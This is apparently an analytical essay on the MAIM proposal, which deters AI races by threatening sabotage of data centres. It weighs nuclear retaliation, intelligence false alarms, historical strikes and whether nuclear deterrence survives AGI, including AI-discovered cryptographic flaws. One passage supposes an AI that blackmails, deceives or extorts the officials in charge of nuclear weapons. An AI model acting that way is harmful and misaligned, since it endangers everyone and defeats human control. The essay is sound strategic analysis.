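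The victim of sabotage may hold back from retaliating for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as not knowing whom to blame. Mueller observes that a state expecting its attack to stay secret is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, but that attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage. Secrecy could therefore protect a state that corrupts some training software, but not one that bombs American data centres, which Mueller thinks nobody could do anonymously.

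The saboteur might also offer to limit its own AI projects. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. If China accepted limits too, a negotiated slowdown would be more attractive to both countries.

A third possibility is that the saboteur limits its attacks because it fears similar attacks on its own AI industry. Mueller doubts that this fear would be enough, because a country losing the race might be glad to trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". To do serious harm in return, the victim would have to attack something other than AI, which could turn a contest over data centres into a wider war.

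### The same threat with and without nuclear weapons

Two hypothetical countries can disable a leading power's AI project with the same cyberattack. One has a secure nuclear arsenal, and the other has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

Suppose the leading power values its project at 100. After the cyberattack, it can launch a conventional military campaign that ends the sabotage and recovers 80 of that value, at a loss of 20. The campaign brings a net gain of 60 against the country without nuclear weapons. Against the nuclear-armed country, it also risks nuclear war, which the leading power counts as a loss of 2,000. A 3 per cent risk of nuclear war cancels the gain, and a 5 per cent risk turns it into an expected loss of 40.

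These numbers are invented for illustration. The cyberattack works equally well in both cases, but the country without nuclear weapons can expect a military campaign in reply. It therefore has less reason to attack, and the leading power has less reason to take its threat seriously.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection a nuclear arsenal can give. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a comparatively tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its weapons programme. Russia may be more relevant to MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja describe its domestic AI programme as weak. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others, since it cannot otherwise compete.

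Nuclear weapons are not the only possible protection. Fearon notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to North Korea's conventional missiles, so a country may be able to deter a close neighbour without nuclear weapons. South Korea and the Netherlands, neither of which has nuclear weapons, could also do great damage to an AI project by refusing to supply it, which is much less provocative than sabotage. Kreps and colleagues list South Korea's Samsung and the Netherlands' ASML among the companies on which advanced AI chips depend. But a nuclear arsenal looks close to indispensable for an open attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed great power.

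### What a state loses by trying

Even a well-protected saboteur may fail to deter a rival, because the rival loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or suffers a crippling attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raised this objection, which is strongest against subtle sabotage. A government that halts voluntarily can use its data centres for something else. It also keeps its computers if a saboteur corrupts a training run, but loses them if the saboteur bombs the building. Bombing is therefore a heavier penalty, but it is also more likely to start a war.

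David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), doubts that sabotage would reliably stop even the AI project it targets. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged nuclear centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware might be even harder to attack, because it is spread across sites with different operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed something wrong.

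Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises in which participants play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed the work, but Abecassis had not yet seen even missile strikes stop it. Abecassis calls the sample limited, and the results depend partly on the organizers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

If sabotage is unreliable, rivals need a further penalty to deter a project. In the earlier example, a government values dominance at 100 and faces a project cost of 10. Suppose sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of success, which is too low to deter the government by itself. Suppose also that rivals can impose the extra penalty only if the project fails, because a dominant state could ignore them. The penalty then has to exceed 50. If sabotage succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 200,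 twice the value of dominance.

It is hard to think of a penalty that large short of a major war. Abecassis concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include attacks on targets other than AI, or even general hostilities. That would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. A harsher punishment also gives the victim more reason to retaliate, so the saboteur would rely more heavily on its own nuclear arsenal for protection.

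Demanding inspections could lead to the same kind of threat. Abecassis calls it circular to threaten sabotage to get inspections, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a red line if it needs inspections to detect the crossing. To get the inspections, the state might first have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI.

Abecassis acknowledges that governments are often cautious. Leaders might give up a gamble with favourable odds if failure meant losing an enormous investment or starting a war. Fear of losing the investment would help MAIM even without a nuclear threat, but fear of war depends largely on how terrible the war would be.

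### Slowing a race instead of stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the cost objection by setting a more modest goal for the threat. Rivals can slow a determined government down, and they can steer its research towards safer methods by threatening to sabotage only the most dangerous ones, above all an intelligence recursion.

For example, a government might value the results of a recursion at 100 and those of slower, supervised research at 60. Without sabotage, it would choose the recursion. If rivals have a 60 per cent chance of stopping a recursion but only a 10 per cent chance of disrupting the slower research, the recursion is worth 40 on average and the slower research 54. The government would then choose the slower research, even though it still wants superintelligence.

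This is a better answer than insisting that sabotage would make every government give up. It works even if sabotage is imperfect, and it needs no punishment that extends beyond AI, so it avoids much of the danger that Abecassis describes. But rivals must be able to tell a recursion from ordinary research and be willing to attack it. Between nuclear powers, that willingness still depends on whether they expect the victim to hold back from retaliating.

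*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that the risk of escalation rises under an unrestrained race as well as under a deterrence regime. This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that the race itself creates the danger. If the race is more dangerous than deterrence, that is a reason to prefer MAIM, but MAIM would still depend just as much on nuclear weapons to keep an attack from growing into a war.

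The threat of sabotage depends most on nuclear retaliation if a government hardens its AI project and ignores every warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not specify these steps, but once cyberattacks have failed, the only ones left on the escalation ladder are missile strikes and broader hostilities.

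## Could nuclear retaliation deter the sabotage itself?

A saboteur's nuclear arsenal can discourage its victim from retaliating, but the victim may also have nuclear weapons, and can threaten to use them against anyone who attacks its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney think this is the biggest reason to doubt that states could credibly threaten sabotage. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might provoke nuclear retaliation, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination than to risk a nuclear war by attacking.

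Delaney adds that the victim could mistake a limited attack for a larger one, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces. A saboteur that meant only to stop a training run might appear to be starting a war.

The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter sabotage even if retaliation is uncertain. Suppose, using invented figures, that China counts American domination as a loss of 1,000 and nuclear war as a loss of 2,000. If a maiming attack would lower the chance of domination by 30 percentage points, it is worth 300 to China, and only a risk of nuclear war above 15 per cent would deter it. But China may doubt that the project is dangerous or that the attack would work. If it expects the attack to lower the chance of domination by only 5 points, the attack is worth 50, and a risk above 2.5 per cent is enough to deter it. Nuclear weapons therefore protect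 an AI project less well as rivals become more convinced that it is about to succeed.

### What the nuclear powers have declared

Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, to mean that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could bring a nuclear strike. The review said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies, and attacks on their nuclear forces or on the systems that command those forces and warn of an attack. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, but one that blacked out several American states would fit its description.

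Sabotage of an AI project might not fit the review's examples. Corrupting a training run kills nobody and may look like an engineering failure, whereas disabling a power station that also supplies a city comes much closer to them. Following the advice to build data centres far from cities would therefore make sabotage safer for the saboteur as well as for civilians, because the sabotage would be less like the attacks that the United States has threatened to answer with nuclear weapons.

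The Biden administration's 2022 review was more restrained, calling deterrence of nuclear attack the fundamental role of American nuclear weapons. But the administration declined to promise never to use them first, on the grounds that rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons able to do strategic damage. Neither review specified whether the loss of an AI project would count.

China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, that it will never use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear reply to a cyberattack or even to a conventional missile strike. American AI projects therefore have some nuclear protection under declared policy, while Chinese projects have none. The difference is probably smaller in practice. An American president could not be sure that China would keep its promise after missiles had landed on its territory, and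 a conventional war might become nuclear without either government choosing it.

China might not believe an American threat of nuclear retaliation, because a nuclear strike on China over a damaged data centre would invite Chinese retaliation against American cities. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a government unwilling to accept MAIM could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, harden its AI projects, and hide how far they had progressed. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed rules. Delaney lists a commitment to severe retaliation among the policies that would suit someone who would rather the United States race ahead on AI than accept MAIM.

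A commitment to nuclear retaliation would be more credible against missile strikes than against cyberattacks. A government might well risk nuclear war after a rival's missiles had killed people on its soil. No government is likely to start one over a training run that produced a disappointing AI, especially if it cannot tell whether a hacker or its own engineers were to blame. Nuclear deterrence would then prevent missile strikes but still allow cyberattacks, as the stability–instability paradox suggests.

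### Hundreds of targets

Covert attacks may not be enough. Rehman and colleagues were among the first to question whether states could carry out the threat of sabotage. One of them, Michael Mazarr, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, the saboteur would have to make the kind of attack that nuclear retaliation deters best.

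The number of targets depends on the saboteur's goal. Crippling a rival's whole AI industry might well require hundreds of strikes. Stopping one intelligence recursion could require far fewer if the developer needs an enormous computer and has only a handful of sites that can house it. Delaney also mentions ways to damage data centres without missiles, such as secretly hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or grid connections. Mazarr's objection is therefore stronger against a campaign to hold back a country's AI for years than against a single act of sabotage, although a determined government could resume a project after one attack.

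Delaney describes a nuclear attack that would solve the problem of numbers. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which damages power grids and electronics over a very wide area. He thinks the United States probably could not intercept every missile if China fired several, and that a few explosions could set AI development back by years. They would also disable much else that runs on electricity. Few attacks on infrastructure would better fit the 2018 review, and this one would also break China's promise, so Delaney rightly puts it at the far end of his list.

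Mazarr also objects that a country that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack may be able to block the attack. This gives a government that fears sabotage a reason to hurry, and gives its rivals a reason to strike early.

### The hair trigger

To strike early, rivals need to know how close the project is. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about another country's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable project from an intolerable one. Rehman and colleagues warn that each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

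Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that rival AI projects are hard to monitor. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more than either, and satellites can't see it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American companies had spent on comparable systems, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, some of them at several sites, so Chinese spies have many places to watch. American spies face the same problem in China, where companies are also harder to infiltrate.

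Spying on an AI project can cause trouble because a spy who learns how far it has progressed may also learn how to copy it, and the country being watched cannot easily tell which the spy intended. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information to make their projects look less advanced than they are.

Because of these problems, a government may miss a real breakthrough and find itself at its rival's mercy, or it may attack a harmless project. Arnold gives the example of a Chinese purchase of advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, which American officials mistake for a rush to build superintelligence.

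False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of being close to superintelligence. Suppose also that an intelligence agency raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when this is true and in 10 per cent of the years when it is not. Real alarms then come in 4.5 per cent of years and false ones in 9.5 per cent, so about two alarms in three are false. The government can demand stronger evidence before it acts, but then it will miss more real breakthroughs.

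Arnold fears that this uncertainty could start a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. The reasoning resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, except that a nuclear first strike protects the attacker by destroying the weapons that would otherwise hit it. Bombing a rival's data centre leaves its missiles and hackers in place, so the attacker's own data centres stay exposed. Striking first therefore gains little unless the rival would use the AI in that data centre to carry out its own attack. That may become true as AI does more of the hacking. Until then, the greater danger is a preventive attack by a government that thinks it is about to lose its last chance to act.

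The hair-trigger objection is also in some tension with the argument that nuclear weapons would deter sabotage. If saboteurs fear a nuclear reply, they will want very good evidence before they attack, so they will seldom act on a false alarm. A critic can still hold both views, because a government might tolerate a rival's progress for years out of fear of nuclear war and then panic when it believes that the alternative is domination. In the invented figures about China, the same 10 per cent risk of nuclear war deters a government that is unsure it will be dominated but not one that is convinced of it.

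War games offer a little evidence on how people behave under this kind of uncertainty. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran one with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. Players who feared that their nuclear systems could be hacked had no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because players who trusted their own cyber weapons were more willing to target the enemy's nuclear forces. This counts somewhat against the hair-trigger objection, but the players were deciding about nuclear weapons, and a covert attack on a data centre is a much easier step.

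*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise that came closer to the subject. Over a series of sessions, participants advised a simulated US National Security Advisor during a crisis over advanced AI. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Leaders' beliefs about superintelligence may therefore matter as much as intelligence reports about a particular data centre.

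### Do red lines have to be clear?

If rivals cannot tell when a project has become intolerable, neither can its builder. The builder may also use salami slicing, advancing in steps too small to provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. Their main example is that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct without defining it and still influence how people behave. They accept that some thresholds are too vague to be useful, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most tasks.

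As a military parallel, Delaney notes that nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably send more aircraft into NATO airspace if it knew nothing would happen to them. He adds that a saboteur can show what its limits are by starting with minor attacks, which leaves time to negotiate. China may need to do this, because it has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, and American officials might think another one was a bluff.

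The reply is right that deterrence can survive some ambiguity, but the power grid is an awkward example for defenders of MAIM. If an ambiguous nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking the American grid, it might also keep them from attacking the data centres connected to it. The threat has not kept rivals from preparing to attack the grid. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt those networks in a future crisis. The threat may have deterred an attack, or China may have had no reason to make one yet.

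Ambiguity is also safer when the victim can survive a misunderstanding. A Russian pilot who strays too far may lose an aircraft, whereas a government that misjudges its rival's patience over superintelligence could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to keep talking about what they would tolerate. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

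### Dangers that any race would bring

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to Arnold, and to Rehman and colleagues, by arguing that the race itself creates the danger. They agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true with or without MAIM. Russia, for example, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging those leading the race or stealing their models.

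*Against racing to AGI* supports part of this answer. It lists preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI, and describes such a war as especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. This reasoning does not depend on a doctrine of sabotage.

But a doctrine can still change how governments react to their fears. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people regard training an AI as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. MAIM would require both attitudes to shift, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that they will. Today, officials who misread a Chinese chip purchase would have to persuade their government to do something almost unthinkable. Under MAIM, they might have a prepared plan and a widely accepted justification, so the same mistake would be more likely to end in an attack. The proposal would therefore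 create some of the danger, even if it didn't cause the fear.

### When the lower rungs stop working

Much of the case for MAIM assumes that cyberattacks and covert sabotage are enough to stop a rival's AI project, which may not remain true. Companies have strong reasons to protect their models from thieves and hackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to keep advanced models away from terrorists. Defences good enough to stop a major power's hackers would also stop the mildest maiming attacks.

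Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, at which even the most capable states would struggle to break in. Weaker security lets rivals see what a project is doing and makes cyberattacks effective, so they have less need to consider missiles. However, it also makes it easier for everyone else to steal from the company.

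One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a model as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might be the safest such attack, since it destroys nothing, gives the thief a share of what it feared its rival would monopolize, and is very unlikely to cause a nuclear war. Good security would prevent theft too.

A saboteur who can neither steal from an AI project nor hack it has only physical attacks left, which are easier to trace and more likely to kill people. If the saboteur uses long-range missiles, the victim may not know until they land whether they carry nuclear warheads. Each of these facts makes nuclear retaliation more likely, or at least easier to threaten. Cybersecurity can therefore defeat small attacks on the project while nuclear weapons deter large ones. A country with both could pursue superintelligence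 fairly safely unless its rivals were desperate enough to risk nuclear war.

Hendrycks and colleagues would regard such a combination as destabilizing, which is why they ask states not to harden their data centres. But a government that isn't seeking domination could still want the combination out of ordinary fear of criminals and spies.

### What past attacks can show

History offers several attacks, planned or carried out, on weapons programmes, nuclear forces and data centres. They differ in who had nuclear weapons.

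| Case | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Did the target? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plans against China's nuclear programme, 1963–64 | Yes | No | No attack |
| Soviet threats against China's nuclear programme, 1969 | Yes | Yes, a small arsenal | No attack |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Yes | No (Iran) | Temporary damage |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | No | Heavy damage and conventional retaliation |
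| Ukrainian drone attack on Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | No | Yes | Bombers destroyed and conventional retaliation |
| Iranian attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026 | No | Not the host countries, but Amazon is American | Attacks made during a war |

In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about restraining China's nuclear programme and found him uninterested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so the case shows that governments can decline to sabotage a programme they greatly fear for other reasons. However, China still had a formal alliance with the Soviet Union, and American officials could not rule out that the Soviets would honour it.

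The Soviet Union faced a similar choice five years later, after fighting had broken out on its border with China. In August 1969 a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. By then China had a few nuclear weapons of its own. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two governments opened talks that autumn. The episode is the closest historical parallel to one nuclear power sabotaging another's strategic programme, and it fits the view that even a small arsenal can protect such a programme. But Moscow also had to consider American disapproval and the prospect of a long conventional war with an enormous country, so nobody can say how much China's bombs influenced the decision.

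The two attacks on Iran show that states will escalate to stop a programme they fear when milder measures can no longer reach it. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges without killing anyone, and American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks. Iran continued to enrich uranium, some of it in a plant beneath a mountain at Fordow. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites for more than a week, and American aircraft then attacked Fordow with the heaviest bunker-busting bombs in their arsenal. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Hendrycks and Khoja use American efforts against Iran as their model of preemption, but such attacks may need repeating, since the United States and Iran were fighting again by March 2026. These events also don't show whether Israel and the United States would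 have bombed Iran if it had been able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Ukraine's attack is stronger evidence against the idea that nuclear weapons deter sabotage. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones launched from trucks hidden deep inside Russia to destroy bombers at several bases, including some of a nuclear-capable type. Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear reply to attacks that disrupted its nuclear forces' ability to respond. A country without nuclear weapons attacked part of those forces anyway, and Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones. Evidently a nuclear power will not always carry out a vaguely worded threat, even when the target is far more sensitive than a data centre.

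However, Russia had been waging a full-scale invasion of Ukraine for more than three years and was already bombing its cities, so Ukraine had much less to lose than China would if it attacked the United States in peacetime. The bombers also mattered least for Russia's ability to retaliate, because its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched. Russia might have responded differently to an attack that threatened those.

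Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that states will treat commercial data centres as military targets. It drew no nuclear response, but the data centres were outside the United States, the war had already begun, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The attack is therefore better evidence of how exposed such buildings are than of what a nuclear power would do to protect its most important AI project.

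American analysts have since discussed such attacks openly. Jacob Stokes wrote in 2026 that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China finished building it. He said officials would have to work out which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

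## If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, is sabotage still needed?

Stokes was willing to consider an American attack on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI. Such an attack makes sense only if living with that AGI would be worse than a serious risk of nuclear war. Fearon doubts that it would be. In his chapter of the September 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. If he is right, a country that loses the AI race keeps the nuclear weapons that guarantee its survival, so it has much less reason to sabotage the winner.

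### Why a lead in AI may not win the auction

Fearon follows Schelling in thinking that nuclear weapons changed politics mainly because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945 a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, which in turn depended on its population and economy. A country as small and poor as North Korea would have needed a great power to protect it, but North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself.

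His comparison of wrestling matches with auctions also applies to AI. Faster economic growth and better drones would make a country a much stronger wrestler. But an auction goes to the side that will accept more risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that only wants to dominate it.

To get out of the auction, a country needs a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps, which depend on sensors, missiles, software and people all working as intended. Nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real enemy, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day. He therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's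 chance of success.

Even a small chance of missing each submarine adds up across a fleet. In a hypothetical case where a country has 12 submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 12 is only 54 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, the attacker has about one chance in nine of missing at least one.

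The defender can respond to each new threat, often with fairly simple technology:

| What AI might do | How Fearon thinks a defender could respond |
|---|---|
| Make the oceans transparent | Deploy decoys, or keep submarines in large inland lakes |
| Predict the defender's plans | Choose between plans with a private coin toss |
| Hack the networks that carry launch orders | Disconnect them from outside networks (air-gapping) and use printed codes |
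| Intercept missiles | Use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably |
| Build a perfect missile shield | Smuggle bombs into the country or send them to its ports by underwater drone |

Fearon considers a near-perfect defence even less likely than a disarming strike. He points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why they could not bring in small nuclear devices.

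But most of these responses take time, and the defender must first realize that it needs them. Fearon acknowledges that delays could matter, but he does not show that a defender would always adapt before a rival could exploit its advantage. A navy can also test part of a disarming strike by practising tracking enemy submarines in peacetime, even if it cannot practise sinking them all at once. And the attempts in the example may not be independent, since a sensor good enough to find one submarine might find all 12.

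He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He thinks such an AI would create worse problems than a broken deterrent, and that a debate which allows AI any imaginable power cannot guide policy. That is a reasonable objection to unlimited speculation, but spies have long blackmailed and deceived officials, and an AI would not need anything like mind control to do this somewhat better.

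### Can a computer find every weapon?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Fearon cites. A disarming strike requires sensor fusion, the combining of readings from satellites, sonar and other instruments into one picture of where the enemy's weapons are. Geist argues that this problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that even an extremely powerful computer could not solve it in time to be useful.

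Lin (2025) explains the reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. Many different arrangements of the enemy's forces could produce the same sensor readings. More sensors rule out some of them, but the computer has to reconcile every new reading with all the others, and the work can grow faster than computing power. For example, if each of 40 objects could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and ten more objects multiply that number by about a thousand.

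But a computer does not have to check every combination. Lin notes that the proof of intractability behind Geist's claim covers only the worst case, and that the situations commanders face may be easier. Lin also notes that an approximate solution may take far less computing than an exact one.

The usefulness of an approximation depends on what the attacker is estimating. A nuclear warhead can destroy a mobile launcher without hitting it directly, so the attacker may need only its rough position. But a rough count of submarines is not enough, because any submarine the attacker missed could still retaliate. Geist's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI can guarantee a complete disarming strike, but it does not prove that such a strike is impossible.

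Geist's argument about deception does not depend on this mathematics and is probably stronger. AI can help hide weapons as well as find them. Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his "fog-of-war machines", which would combine fake images, imitation signals and objects designed to fool an enemy's AI. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute adds underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine.

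Lin thinks the defender has an advantage in this contest because it knows its own forces and can test its decoys against simulated attacks. The attacker has to plan without knowing which decoys it will meet. But a defender that believes its weapons are still hidden may not build decoys.

### Temporary windows

In *Foreign Affairs*, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reached a conclusion close to Fearon's, that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, but they put more weight than Fearon on what could go wrong. They explained their view at length in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and podcasts about careers and global problems.

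Submarines seem to be the nuclear forces safest from attack. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at searching large numbers of images. But the defender can hide launchers under netting, build decoys or drive faster, and none of this requires advanced AI.

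Lalwani and Winter-Levy also consider an attack on the networks that carry launch orders. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

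This holds only if countries adapt as fast as AI improves. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. A defender can therefore fall behind for years, though the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Lalwani says that a very fast improvement in AI "could really change the calculus".

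Such a window would be especially dangerous if the defender could not see it. Rivals would notice if a country covered the ocean with sensors or built an enormous missile shield, but they might not notice if it used AI to learn more from the intelligence it already collected.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy also leave open how complete a disarming strike must be. Suppose AI lets the United States destroy 90 per cent of China's nuclear weapons. Many academics say this would change little, since the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate American cities. But US policy has long sought to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If American leaders agreed, China's deterrent could weaken long before a perfect strike became possible. This is a serious gap in Fearon's argument too, although he thinks few leaders would ever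 find the gains worth the remaining risk.

### What AI has found in cryptography

Winter-Levy finds cyberattacks harder to assess than any other threat to nuclear forces. Fearon is more confident, writing that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make the radio links to nuclear forces impenetrable. He suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Discoveries in 2026 make the encryption look less dependable.

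In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing messages designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That version had seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Neither attack affected systems in use.

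The next disclosure did concern systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws do not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the companies will not publish their methods.

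The statement was about the internet, and governments keep the details of their nuclear communications secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses matter for launch orders. But the weaknesses show that AI can find flaws in mathematics that people had relied on for years, so Fearon's confidence in encryption alone looks too high.

His printed codes are more secure. If the sender and receiver share a table of random codes and use each one only once, somebody who breaks the encryption will find only a meaningless code, and no amount of computing power can recover the order from it. But a spy could still steal the table, and an enemy could jam the signal.

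The discovery also shows how a hidden window might open. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public, so for a while the United States may have known about them when its rivals did not. No public evidence suggests that it used this knowledge against anyone's nuclear forces. The American call to adopt the new standards helps other countries close the window, if they can replace their systems quickly enough.

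### Cheap interceptors and cheap satellites

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) challenges the approach of asking whether a disarming strike is technically possible. He argues that deterrence has survived because the equipment for such a strike costs too much, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could launch enough radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, and enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survived its first strike, so the strike would not have to be perfect.

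His main example compares the cost of a missile with the cost of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the country that is behind still pays $1 million per missile, the defence wins. That country's obvious response, building more missiles, would bankrupt it.

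This is a good challenge to Fearon, who rarely mentions what the responses he lists would cost. But Pimpale's example requires the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

Pimpale's evidence doesn't easily support even a tenfold cut in costs. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending at two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to pay for materials, manufacturing and launches, so their costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. Pimpale expects AI to make some manufacturing cheaper too, but a tenfold cut would require eliminating most manufacturing costs. Decoys, netting and smuggled bombs would also remain cheap.

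His scenario is still more worrying than a sudden perfect strike, because it doesn't depend on a single breakthrough. But a country would need years to launch so many satellites and interceptors. Its rivals could watch the launches and would have time to respond, if they could afford to.

### A smaller reason to attack

Given these arguments, a well-prepared nuclear power could probably keep its deterrent against a rival with better AI, unless the AI improved very quickly. That would weaken MAIM's second premise, that a state which keeps control of superintelligence can dominate its rivals and so threaten their survival. The state may be richer and better armed than its rivals, but it cannot safely invade them or force them to surrender if they can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. As Goldstein and Salib write in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner of the race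 would not then "rule the world".

The earlier invented figures show how much the motive for sabotage might shrink. When China counted American domination as a loss of 1,000, it would accept up to a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war to carry out an effective maiming attack. If China instead expects to keep its deterrent and counts an American lead as a loss of only 100, the same attack is worth a tenth as much, and China would accept a risk of at most 1.5 per cent.

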